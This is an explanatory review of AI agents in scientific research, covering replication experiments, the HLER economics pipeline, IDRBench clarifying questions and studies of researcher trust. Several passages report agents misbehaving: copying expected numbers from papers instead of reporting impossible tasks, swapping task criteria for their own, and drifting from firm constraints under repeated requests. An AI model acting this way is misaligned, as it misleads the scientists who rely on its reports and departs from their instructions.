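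The human-only teams may also have tried harder because they knew others had AI. Members of the other teams may have felt less responsible for the result. The human-only teams also had slightly more coding experience, an average of 9.4 years versus 8.0 for the AI-assisted teams. That difference could be due to chance, but the statistical adjustment covered seniority and not years of coding.

Random assignment makes it likely that access to ChatGPT lowered the number of major errors found, but it doesn't show how. The chat transcripts are public, so a researcher could check whether ChatGPT had approved the faulty lines or nobody had asked about them, but the transcripts don't record what people read for themselves.

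Disappointing results are not unusual for human-AI teams. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone did better than AI alone. The replication games look like such a case, yet teams given ChatGPT were no better at reproducing results than teams without it, and they found fewer major errors. The comparison is loose, because an AI-led team isn't the same as AI working alone.

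### What newer agents can reproduce

Agents have since become much better at rerunning published analyses. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and had them work without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Both agents can install missing packages and run code in a full computing environment, which removes some of the obstacles that the AI-led teams faced. The test was also favourable because, apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, it included only results that had come out the same in three manual runs.

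The trend is similar on CORE-Bench, which tests agents on rerunning code from several fields. The best agent solved 19% of its hardest tasks in 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks on a corrected version. Judging a paper has been harder for agents than rerunning its code. The best score was 36.6% on *REPRO-Bench* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), where agents assess whether a social-science paper's main findings agree with its data and code.

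Giving an agent more context can make it worse at checking results. In the ten impossible tasks, data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. With only the files, both agents did so every time. When they also had the published article, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they tended to take the expected numbers from the text. Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Codex's accuracy fell further, to 60.0%, but Claude Code scored 70.0%, no worse than with the article alone. Ten tasks are too few for precise comparisons. The AI-led teams had to give ChatGPT both the article and a picture of the target result, which could encourage it to take the expected numbers in the same way.

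In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by withholding the original code. Their agents had to rebuild the analyses in 48 papers from the data and a description of the methods, with the results blanked out. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients had the right sign, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. Many of the mismatches arose because the original papers had left something out. One left out which number stood for Democrats in the data, and one agent guessed 100 while another guessed 200, which was correct.

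But more description doesn't always help. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to test one claim from each of 180 studies, using the original data or, where that was unavailable, data from a later replication. Among the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but closely matched the effect size in only 24%. With just the abstract, the share of close matches was 22%. Perhaps the full papers also lacked the details that mattered.

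Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of these studies. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of them, while the human analysts agreed in 83%. This doesn't show that Claude was more accurate, because the human analysts may have chosen different but defensible methods, and a model that repeats an original mistake also counts as agreeing.

The closest successor to the replication games is a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues. Five of its authors reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 running in Codex and 25 without AI. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. No session with the agent hit the limit, and in 19 of the 25 the agent needed no human help after the initial setup. AI did not save time in 2024, but it now does, at least for this kind of work.

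No one appears to have retested the finding about missed errors. Nadgir and colleagues measured time and had no verified answers to compare the results with, so it's unknown whether people missed more errors in the faster sessions. When an agent does all the work, the person may read even less of the code than the AI-assisted teams did.

Newer models may make up for this by finding errors themselves. Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare the rebuilt code with the original and explain why the results differed. Human auditors agreed that 49 of 53 differences it had flagged were meaningful, but confirmed its explanation of the source in only 33 of those 49. The audit didn't count differences the model missed.

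## HLER: limiting research questions to what the dataset can answer

The replication teams looked for errors in finished studies, but a scientist can also prevent some errors by limiting what the assistant may investigate. HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system released in March 2026, does this for empirical economics. It uses several language-model agents, each handling one part of the job, and inspects the dataset before proposing research questions. In the first evaluation, 87% of its questions were feasible with the data and methods at hand, compared with 41% when the same model knew only the dataset's name and the general topic. Even the feasible questions may not be the ones the scientist wanted to ask.

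### From the dataset to a draft

The researcher gives HLER a field, such as labour economics, and perhaps a broad constraint. The system then works through six steps:

1. One agent inspects the files and records which variables and years they contain.
2. Another computes summary statistics and flags problems such as missing values.
3. A third reads both reports and proposes candidate questions, about six per run on average.
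4. A screening agent scores each candidate on feasibility.
5. The language model plans the analysis, and ordinary statistical software runs it.
6. One agent drafts a paper and another reviews it. The reviewer can ask for new analyses, and most papers settle after two or three rounds.

The researcher makes decisions at two points. After step 4, the researcher sees the scored candidate questions and chooses one. No results exist yet, so the choice can't be based on which answer looks good. At the end, the researcher decides whether the manuscript should go any further.

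Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, describe a later version with a third decision between the other two. The researcher approves or rejects the identification strategy, which is the argument that a comparison reveals cause and effect. At this point the researcher can see diagnostic tests but not the final estimates.

Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for how much of their oversight researchers should devote to a decision point like this rather than to watching the whole workflow. The best share is ln(χna/z)/a, where n is the number of candidates, a and z measure how productive the two kinds of oversight are, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer in quality. With invented values of χ = 2 and a = z = 4, the best share is 17% for one candidate and 69% for eight. Nobody has measured χ, a or z, so the formula suggests only that a longer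 list of candidates deserves more attention.

Other systems use similar restrictions. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives its hypothesis generator a summary of the data and a description of the available tests. Li, Xu and He (2026) instead restrict the sources, basing their system's ideas on about 13,000 economics papers.

### One question that survived

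In one run, the researcher asked for questions about labour economics and rural women in China. HLER used the China Health and Nutrition Survey, with 285 variables and 57,203 observations from 1989 to 2011. The Carolina Population Center's adult questionnaire for the survey includes questions on work status, occupation and wages.

HLER proposed eight questions, seven of them feasible. The HLER paper doesn't list the rejected one, so the first three rows below use invented questions to show how screening should work.

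| Candidate question | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Covid-19 pandemic push rural women out of paid work? | Ruled out | The data end in 2011 |
| Did the rural health insurance introduced around 2006 reduce inflammation among working women? | Ruled out | The survey has no blood tests from before 2009 |
| How much does schooling raise women's wages, using distance to school as an instrument? | Ruled out | HLER can't run instrumental-variable models |
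| Does higher education attainment reduce the occupational gender gap among rural women in China? | Survives | The data include education and occupation |

The surviving question ranked highest, and the researcher chose it, but it has problems that a list of variables wouldn't reveal. Measuring a gender gap requires comparing women with men, and the developers describe no such comparison. The main regression related education to occupational category, using changes within the same person over time. Most adults have finished school, so the estimate depends on the few whose education changed. Occupational category is also a crude measure of how women fare at work, since two people in the same category can earn very different wages.

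The profiling agent had warned that education and occupation might influence each other. The reviewer agent raised the same concern about the first draft, and over three rounds of revision the reviewer's score for the paper's identification rose from 3.2 to 5.8 out of 10. The extra analyses may have improved the paper, but they couldn't turn the regression into a study of the gender gap.

The insurance question in the table resembles one that HLER proposed in a later run. According to Zhu and colleagues, the system planned to compare inflammation in rural and urban residents before and after 2006, and the question passed the first human decision. A test then showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the policy, and the researcher declined to approve the paper. Zhu and colleagues present this as a success for the final decision point. However, the China Health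 and Nutrition Survey's *biomarker data* page describes the inflammation marker as part of the 2009 wave, and GHDx, a catalogue of health datasets, also dates the addition of blood tests to 2009. If no earlier wave measured the marker, the question was infeasible from the start, and it is unclear what the test compared. A screening step would miss this problem if it checked only whether a variable exists and not whether it was measured in the years the question needs.

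### How good the evidence is

The March evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and covered 14 runs on three datasets: the China survey, the UK Biobank health database, and population registers from Liaoning province under the Qing dynasty.

| | HLER | Same model, given only the dataset's name and the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions proposed | 79 | 82 |
| Feasible questions | 69 (87%) | 34 (41%) |
| Needed variables missing from the data | 4 | 20 |
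| Design didn't fit the structure of the data | 6 | 17 |
| Remaining infeasible questions | 0 | 11 |

This difference is large, but the baseline was weak. A model that hasn't seen the list of variables has to guess them, and few scientists would ask for questions about a dataset without describing it. The result shows that giving the assistant the codebook helps, but not whether adding a strict limit works better than providing the codebook alone.

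A question counted as feasible only if the variables existed, the design fitted the data, and HLER itself supported the method. The 11 remaining questions presumably failed the last criterion, so an economist with other software might have been able to answer them.

Two researchers judged each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The developers don't report how often the researchers disagreed or whether they knew which system had written each question. Questions from the same run may resemble each other, in which case the 161 questions provide less evidence than 161 independent ones would.

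Twelve of the 14 runs produced a complete paper. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees, but these figures leave out the researcher's time.

Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger test in June 2026. They compared HLER, which now included three human decisions, with a version that had none and let the model write its own code to prepare and analyse the data. Each version completed 100 runs across four datasets. Three reviewers with PhD-level training judged every run by majority vote, without being told which version had produced it.

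| | HLER | No human decisions, model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Results consistent with the text | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The bottom row exaggerates HLER's advantage. Thirty-five of its runs lacked credible identification, but only 16 counted as failures, because the scoring rules treated a run as a success if the human stopped it over a flaw. A system that stopped every run would have had no failures. Stopping a bad study is useful, but the scientist still doesn't have a good one. On identification alone, HLER roughly halved the share of bad designs, from 69% to 35%. Reviewers could also have worked out which version they were judging when a record ended with a human refusal.

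The feasibility figures from the June test are weaker evidence about restricting questions than they appear, because both versions used the same prompts to generate hypotheses. The gap must have come largely from the human decisions and the fixed code. A smaller experiment, with 20 runs per condition, was designed to separate the effects of these two. The full system failed in four runs. Removing only the human decisions raised this to seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing only the fixed code led to nine failures, and removing both led to 14.

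The advantage was largest for the Liaoning registers, where the failure rate was 16% with HLER and 88% without. Zhu and colleagues found only two results for this dataset on PubMed, compared with thousands for each of the others, and suggest that oversight helps most with datasets that appear least in the model's training data. This is plausible, because a model can't easily guess the variables in an obscure register, but the other three datasets don't follow the pattern, since the least published of them had the smallest gap.

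### Feasible questions with bad answers

Restricting the question to existing variables does little to prevent confounding. In another run described by Zhu and colleagues, HLER studied whether health insurance for urban employees in China made older people spend more on outpatient care. The data had the right variables, and the system used an advanced machine-learning method to adjust for differences between people. But people's insurance often changed when they retired, and poor health can cause retirement, so no adjustment in the study could separate the effect of insurance from the effect of illness. The final draft described an association instead of an effect, which was more accurate but no longer answered the original question.

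*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives an example in which the missing information is harder to see. To estimate whether a care programme lowers medical costs, a team uses an AI assistant to compare how costs change over time in two groups. The regression runs, and the groups look similar. But the team has only two periods of data from before the programme, so it can't test whether costs in the two groups were already moving in parallel, as the method requires.

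A feasible question can also be trivial or redundant. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, describe a rapid increase in papers that each link one factor to one illness using a large US health survey. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 papers on this survey that tested the same pairing as another paper. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. The timing doesn't prove that AI wrote them.

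Revision is unlikely to rescue a dull question. In HLER's March runs, the reviewer agent's average score for clarity rose by 2.1 points between the first and final drafts, but its score for novelty rose by only 0.3. (The same model wrote and reviewed the papers, so even these gains are uncertain.)

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, reached a similar conclusion about a different system, which looks for policy changes suited to statistical study. Li compared 912 of its papers with 41 by human economists and attributed about 71% of the quality gap to weaker ideas. About 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences as their basic method, compared with 24% of the human ones. This narrow choice of methods is more informative than the size of the quality gap, because language models did the scoring and the human papers all came from two leading journals.

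### Answering a different question

Limiting research questions to what the available data can answer can make the assistant's work less faithful to the scientist's intent. *Augmenting Research Ideation with Data* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a study of how diplomats' childhood experiences of the environment affect their positions in climate negotiations. No suitable data exist, so an assistant that knows about conference attendance records might instead propose to study diplomats' professional backgrounds. That project is reasonable, but a scientist interested in the effects of childhood experiences would do better to collect new data.

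Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model sees short descriptions of the available datasets but remains free to ignore them. Graduate-level judges compared 50 pairs of ideas. They judged the idea generated with the descriptions more feasible in 46.5% of comparisons and the other idea more feasible in 26.4%. On overall quality, the split was 43.4% to 41.9%, which is no real difference.

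Assistants sometimes narrow the data without being asked. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, reports that agents often replaced the criterion in the task with their own. For example, an agent might test only the genes on a list it had written itself instead of the whole dataset. In *DAComp* (2025), a test of data-analysis agents, one agent left two required sources out of its plan and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and its later steps couldn't make up for the missing 23%.

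Deliberate exclusions need just as much scrutiny, because each one changes the specification. HLER's study of rural women used 19,466 of the survey's 57,203 observations. Income was missing for 23% of the full survey, so a study of earnings would have to drop about 13,000 observations or estimate the missing values. If farmers were less likely to report an income, dropping the observations without one would change which women the study describes. The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* cites a review of 341 studies of the US health survey, many of which didn't explain why they used only part of the data. A scientist can also choose exclusions to suit a belief, as a later section discusses.

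Even a well-chosen restriction may not last if the scientist only states it in words. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) reports a test in which seven models received research briefs with firm constraints and then repeated requests for improvements, such as a more novel design. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in a single attempt and in 36.6% of those written under repeated requests. The models could still recite the constraints almost perfectly when asked. Blocking access to excluded data, as Queen and colleagues did with DiscoveryAgent, is safer.

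Scientists are less likely to end up with a substitute question if they write down the one they intend to ask before seeing HLER's candidates. HLER keeps a record of every question it generated, including those nobody chose. If the intended question is missing from that record or is listed as infeasible, the scientist can look for other data before settling for a question this dataset can answer.

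## IDRBench: clarifying questions in literature research

HLER can rule out a question by inspecting the dataset, but a literature search has no list of variables to check a request against. A scientist who asks for a review of gut bacteria and health might want a survey of biochemistry or advice about diet, and the assistant can either guess or ask. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much asking helps. Seven language models each wrote reports on 100 topics, once on their own and once with the chance to question a simulated user. When the models could ask questions, their reports came closer to a target report in about three-quarters of cases and ended up further from it in a fifth.

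### Shortened requests and a well-informed user

The models worked as deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a long report. Feng and colleagues took 100 pairs of requests and reports from an existing benchmark. The pairs cover 22 fields, and half are in English and half in Chinese. Many requests were detailed enough to leave an agent little to ask about, so the researchers had a language model shorten each one by 10% to 90% and checked the results by hand. They left the reports unchanged and used them as targets.

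One of the original requests mentioned colorectal cancer and covered the main gut probiotics, how prebiotics work, which harmful bacteria matter, what toxins they produce, and what this means for diet. The shortened version keeps probiotics, prebiotics, harmful bacteria and diet but omits the cancer and the toxins. An agent that sees only this version has to ask about them, guess, or leave them out.

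All seven models used the same software, which divides the work into planning, research and writing. For the interactive runs, Feng and colleagues added two roles. An evaluator decides whether a question is worth the interruption and, if so, a questioner writes one or two questions. The agent could stop to ask at most five times: once during planning, three times during research and once before writing.

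GPT-5.1 played the user and had access to the target report. Its instructions were to steer the agent towards a similar report without mentioning the target, in answers of under 50 words. If the agent asked about something minor or offered misleading options, the simulated user was to redirect it to what mattered, which few real users could do as well.

### Scoring a report against its target

The alignment score is the average of five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest compares the two reports as wholes. A small language model converts each report into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between the lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score is

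*similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2,*

multiplied by 100. Unrelated lists therefore still score 50, which makes differences look smaller than they are. GPT-5.1's reports rose from 84.92 to 87.54 on this measure, equivalent to a rise in the cosine from about 0.70 to 0.75.

Three other measures apply the same formula to sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks. A passage counts as matched if its similarity to some passage in the other report is at least 0.8. A report loses points for omitting material that the target contains and for adding material it lacks.

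The fifth measure compares how well the new report and the target cover the original, detailed request. A model lists 8 to 20 requirements from that request, and GPT-4.1 rates how well each report covers each one, from 0 to 5. If the target gets 4 for an item and the new report gets 3, the new report earns three-quarters of the credit for that item. It earns no extra credit for scoring higher than the target.

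This last measure is probably the closest to intent, and the best models had little room to improve on it. GPT-5.1 scored 95.61 without questions and 96.79 with them. It gained more in matching the target's chunks (5.77 points) and sentences (4.39 points). Even with the shortened requests, GPT-5.1 covered nearly everything in the original ones, so the questions mostly helped it resemble one particular answer.

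### What the questions gained and cost

| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Average turns used | Added model cost per report | Tasks better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 1.32 | $0.113 | 63 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 1.93 | $1.233 | 77 / 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 3.41 | $0.359 | 72 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 2.70 | $0.039 | 74 / 23 |
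| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 1.08 | $0.083 | 77 / 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 3.10 | −$0.006 | 65 / 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 4.62 | $0.005 | 93 / 6 |

The average gain was 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). Of the 700 pairs of reports, 521 (74.4%) improved, 139 (19.9%) got worse, and the other 40 changed by half a point or less.

Weaker models generally gained more because they had more room to improve. Still, Llama 4 Maverick with questions scored well below GPT-5.1 without them. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may gain less if they start closer to the target. But the gain doesn't depend only on the starting score, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 started almost level with GPT-5.1 and gained about one and a half points more.

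Asking clarifying questions more often didn't reliably help. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points with about one turn per report. Qwen3-235B used three times as many turns but gained only 5.71 points, and it did worse on 31 of its 100 tasks.

An agent that receives the same request twice may write two rather different reports, and the confidence interval doesn't account for this variation. Some of the 139 declines are probably due to chance, as are some of the 521 improvements, so the experiment can't show that questions spoil one report in five. Repeated autonomous runs on each topic would show how much the score varies between identical runs.

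The added model costs were mostly small, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost per report more than doubled, from $0.99 to $2.22. A person's time and effort are harder to estimate because the user was a program, but the lengths of the English exchanges give a rough idea. At three-quarters of a word per token, a GPT-5.1 user would read about 250 words of questions per report and write 120 words of answers, which takes three minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A Llama 4 Maverick user would write about 440 words, which takes eleven minutes. Thinking about the answers takes longer than typing them, and the user also has to be there when the questions arrive.

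### How much the first question is worth

Feng and colleagues also tested when questions help most. On 30 of the tasks, they let two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, ask questions at only one stage at a time. Each stage's share is its gain divided by the gain from questions at all stages. For planning with Gemini, this is (75.78 − 73.71) / (78.39 − 73.71), or 44%.

| When the model could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro score | Share of full gain | Llama 4 Maverick score | Share of full gain |
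|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | – | 53.49 | – |
| Planning only | 75.78 | 44% | 62.31 | 91% |
| Research only | 75.27 | 33% | 57.69 | 43% |
| Just before writing | 74.26 | 12% | 55.18 | 17% |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 100% | 63.23 | 100% |

Planning was the best single stage for both models, even though it allowed only one turn and research allowed three. Llama's shares add up to about 150%, so its questions at different stages must have produced much the same benefit. Gemini's add up to 89%, which suggests that its later questions added something new. With only 30 tasks, part of the difference between the models could be luck.

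A scientist who can spare only a few minutes should therefore spend them at the start. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that the value of clarification fell even faster on long agent tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work, whereas clarifying the inputs remained useful until about halfway. Asking for the first time after the midpoint led to worse results than never asking. Late questions still helped a little in IDRBench, perhaps because an agent there can reorganise its notes before writing, whereas an agent on a long task can't always undo its earlier actions.

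### A close match can still be wrong

Matching a target report measures only faithfulness to the user's intent, and only as far as the target represents what the user wants. Feng and colleagues state that the score doesn't assess factual accuracy, citations or source quality. If the target says that a probiotic slows tumour growth, a sentence claiming that it speeds up tumour growth would use nearly the same words and could well count as a match. And if the target is wrong, an agent that finds the right answer may lose points.

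The simulated user's answers and the score also come from the same document, so an agent that follows the user's hints should score higher almost automatically. Feng and colleagues checked whether the user was dictating the report. A model classified 97.91% of the answers as statements of preference and 2.09% as containing content that the report itself should supply. Giving the simulated user only a summary 10 to 20% as long as the target document lowered the scores of three models by at most 1.2 points. The gains don't seem to come from copying. But this user knows exactly what the finished report should look like before the work begins, while real people may work out what they want only when they see a draft, as Long and Chilton pointed out.

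The questioner is told to ask about the big picture and avoid technical details, which limits what the test can show about science. Those details can decide a scientific result. In the Moorfields analysis, 184 eyes were left out because of how a boundary value was handled. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions in computational science, gives the example of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The fluid may pass smoothly or break up into eddies, depending on its speed and viscosity and the size of the cylinder, and an assistant that skips a clarifying question simulates the wrong kind of flow.

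Feng and colleagues also ran a very small test with real people, in which two participants answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.25 without questions to 76.76 with human answers and 78.42 with simulated ones, so human answers produced about 77% of the gain from simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the participants weren't working on their own requests, and Feng and colleagues, who describe the test only briefly, don't say whether the participants had read the target reports. Real users can also get tired or miss a question while in a meeting, unlike simulated ones.

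*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) argues that testing personalised research assistants requires real users. Its prototype, MyScholarQA, offers an alternative to asking questions. It lists what it has inferred about users and what it plans to do, and they can edit items or switch them off. A user who reads these lists can catch a wrong assumption that the assistant would never have asked about.

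### Seven reasons to pause

Someone has to decide when an assistant should interrupt its user. In January 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues published explicit rules for this in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*. Their system, called Deep Research, searches the literature and analyses data in cycles that take minutes. In its semi-autonomous mode, a separate agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or wait for the user, with a default limit of five cycles. The examples below are invented.

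| The system pauses when | Example from a review of gut bacteria and cancer |
|---|---|
| Findings contradict each other on the main hypothesis | Some studies find that a bacterium protects against cancer, others that it promotes it |
| The user's intent is ambiguous | "Gut health" could mean cancer risk or everyday digestion |
| The next steps lead in incompatible directions | The review could turn to trials in people or to mechanisms in mice |
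| The same evidence supports competing conclusions | Patients with tumours have less of a bacterium, which could be a cause or an effect |
| The next step is a complex analysis that the user didn't request | The system wants to train a model on thousands of genomes |
| The hypothesis is well supported and stable | Two more searches leave the conclusion unchanged |
| More work would add little | The review already answers the question |

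When the system pauses, the user can approve the plan, remove tasks, add data or rewrite the objective. In fully autonomous mode, it runs for up to 20 cycles by default, or until it has no further steps to propose, so the scientist has to define success in advance.

These are sensible reasons to interrupt someone, but most of them depend on a language model detecting ambiguity or contradiction. The rule about unrequested analyses is easier to enforce because it mainly requires comparing the plan with the request. None of the rules would have caught the missing eyes. The results were stable and consistent, so the system might have paused only to report that it had finished.

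Weidener and colleagues didn't test whether the pauses come at the right moments. They tested only the data-analysis component, which answered 48.8% of open questions correctly on a benchmark of computational biology. That was a record at the time, but a system that gets half its analyses wrong could easily settle on a stable and mistaken hypothesis. (The section on AutoResearchClaw covers SmartPause, another way of deciding when to stop.)

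### Agents that don't ask

A pause rule is also useless if the agent never invokes it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report. They tried three versions:

- With no way to ask questions, the agent scored 0.39 out of 1.
- With a tool called ask_user and encouragement to seek feedback, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36.
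- With instructions to use the tool before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

Nobody answered the agent's questions; each one triggered an automatic message telling it to continue. The drop to 0.24 therefore shows that interruptions can do harm when they bring no information. Language models also become less reliable over many turns, as the next section describes, which may have contributed to the drop. Ten tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the gap between 0.39 and 0.36 could easily be chance.

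In the second version, the agent asked only one question, even though it had a tool for asking questions and had been encouraged to use it. When an important resource was unavailable, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When it was forced to ask, about 71% of its questions requested an assessment of its work, and only 4% asked the user to correct something.

In IDRBench, by contrast, the models used between 72% and 100% of their planning turns. The models and tasks were different, but IDRBench's software also has a separate step for deciding whether to ask, and the prompt for that step includes the advice that "a well-targeted question often saves more effort than it costs". Developers who want an assistant to ask questions should probably build in such a step instead of only providing a tool for asking them.

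### What researchers check and distrust

Real scientists often accept an AI's answer without replying to it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, produced the study, and chat records can't show how often people checked an answer elsewhere. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also a substantial demand for verification of its output.

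*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) examines what that checking involves. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, 15 researchers thought aloud as they used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses language models to search and summarise papers. Most were doctoral students, and their fields ranged from astrophysics to labour history. They started from a paper close to their own field, followed up related work and judged Elicit's summaries.

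All 15 relied on signs of a paper's reputation. They looked for authors they knew, and otherwise considered the methods, citation counts and journal. This is a quick way to decide what to read, but it is little help in checking whether the AI has summarised the paper correctly. It also works against good papers by unknown authors and is least useful to newcomers, who know the fewest names.

Eight of the researchers also checked details such as names, years and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Looking up a citation shows whether the paper exists, but a real paper may still be unrelated to the claim. One neuroscientist said of a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." To spot an irrelevant citation, a researcher has to know something about the subject or at least look at the abstract.

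They distrusted the tools for several reasons. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. Nine didn't know where the results came from or why the tool had chosen them. A library scientist pointed out that researchers can't report their sources properly if they don't know which databases the tool searched. Two worried about their own data, and one of them feared that an unpublished research question could leak through a prompt. That fear could also make scientists reluctant to answer clarifying questions, since a useful answer may reveal the idea behind the project.

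In UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (October 2026), Gautam says researchers became more suspicious of a tool the more confident it sounded. This seems to be the opposite of automation bias, though people may distrust a tool and still overlook what it leaves out. People thinking aloud on a recorded call may also be more careful than usual, although Gautam believes the method reduces the effect of being observed.

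Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) reports similar concerns from interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 is a research institute that builds AI tools for scientists. Several of the interviewees check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

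Missing studies are harder to check for than false claims. A scientist can look up every paper in a review and still not know which papers the assistant left out. Clarifying questions don't solve this, and they could make it worse if the answers reveal the scientist's preferred conclusion. A list of the assistant's search terms and rejected papers would help. Ai2 also proposes testing whether assistants overlook contradictory evidence, but it hasn't developed a test yet.

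### What they keep for themselves

In the think-aloud study, nine of the 15 researchers insisted on making the central scholarly judgments themselves, such as whether a paper is relevant or a claim is correct. Ten gave AI mainly supporting work, such as organising papers, taking notes and summarising large bodies of literature. A doctoral student who studies technology for older adults hesitated to use AI even for literature reviews, because she thinks a review has to explain how her research builds on earlier work rather than only list what each paper did.

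An assistant could ask her about this, but a useful answer would contain much of the review's argument. Three of the researchers said that detailed prompts shift work back to the user. One said he sometimes had to write a long paragraph to get an answer that was both relevant and specific. IDRBench avoids this problem because its simulated user can draw on a finished report.

Scientists differ in which tasks they would give to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist interviewed by Ai2 wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some interviewees welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work. Liao and colleagues' records suggest that many scientists are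 more willing than the biologist to let AI suggest ideas. They often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when exploring new directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

Some scientists also do a task themselves to learn from it. One early-career biologist told Ai2 they deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills to teach to future students. Automating a familiar procedure may save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee who has never done it by hand may not be able to tell when the assistant gets it wrong.

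## Instructions given piece by piece: the multi-turn conversation experiments

A scientist who narrows a question, restricts the data and corrects drafts ends up with a request spread over many messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this spreading alone by giving language models the same instructions either all at once or one piece per message. Giving the instructions in pieces lowered scores by an average of 39%. The gains from clarifying questions in IDRBench don't contradict this, because the answers added information missing from the request. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and the models it tested are now old. Newer models still lose points on the same tasks, but coding agents that can run their own code sometimes do better when requests come in stages.

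### How the experiments worked

Laban and colleagues took complete instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces. One instruction was a school maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first piece asks how long he will need, and each later piece adds one fact. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before receiving the piece about melting will get three.

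Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The model under test could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem at any turn, and it was not told that more facts were coming. The conversation ended when the model got the right answer or the pieces ran out. Only its best answer counted, so it had several chances in the piecemeal version but only one with the complete instruction.

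As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Scores with the list averaged 95% of those with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each version, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the two most capable models in the test:

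| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
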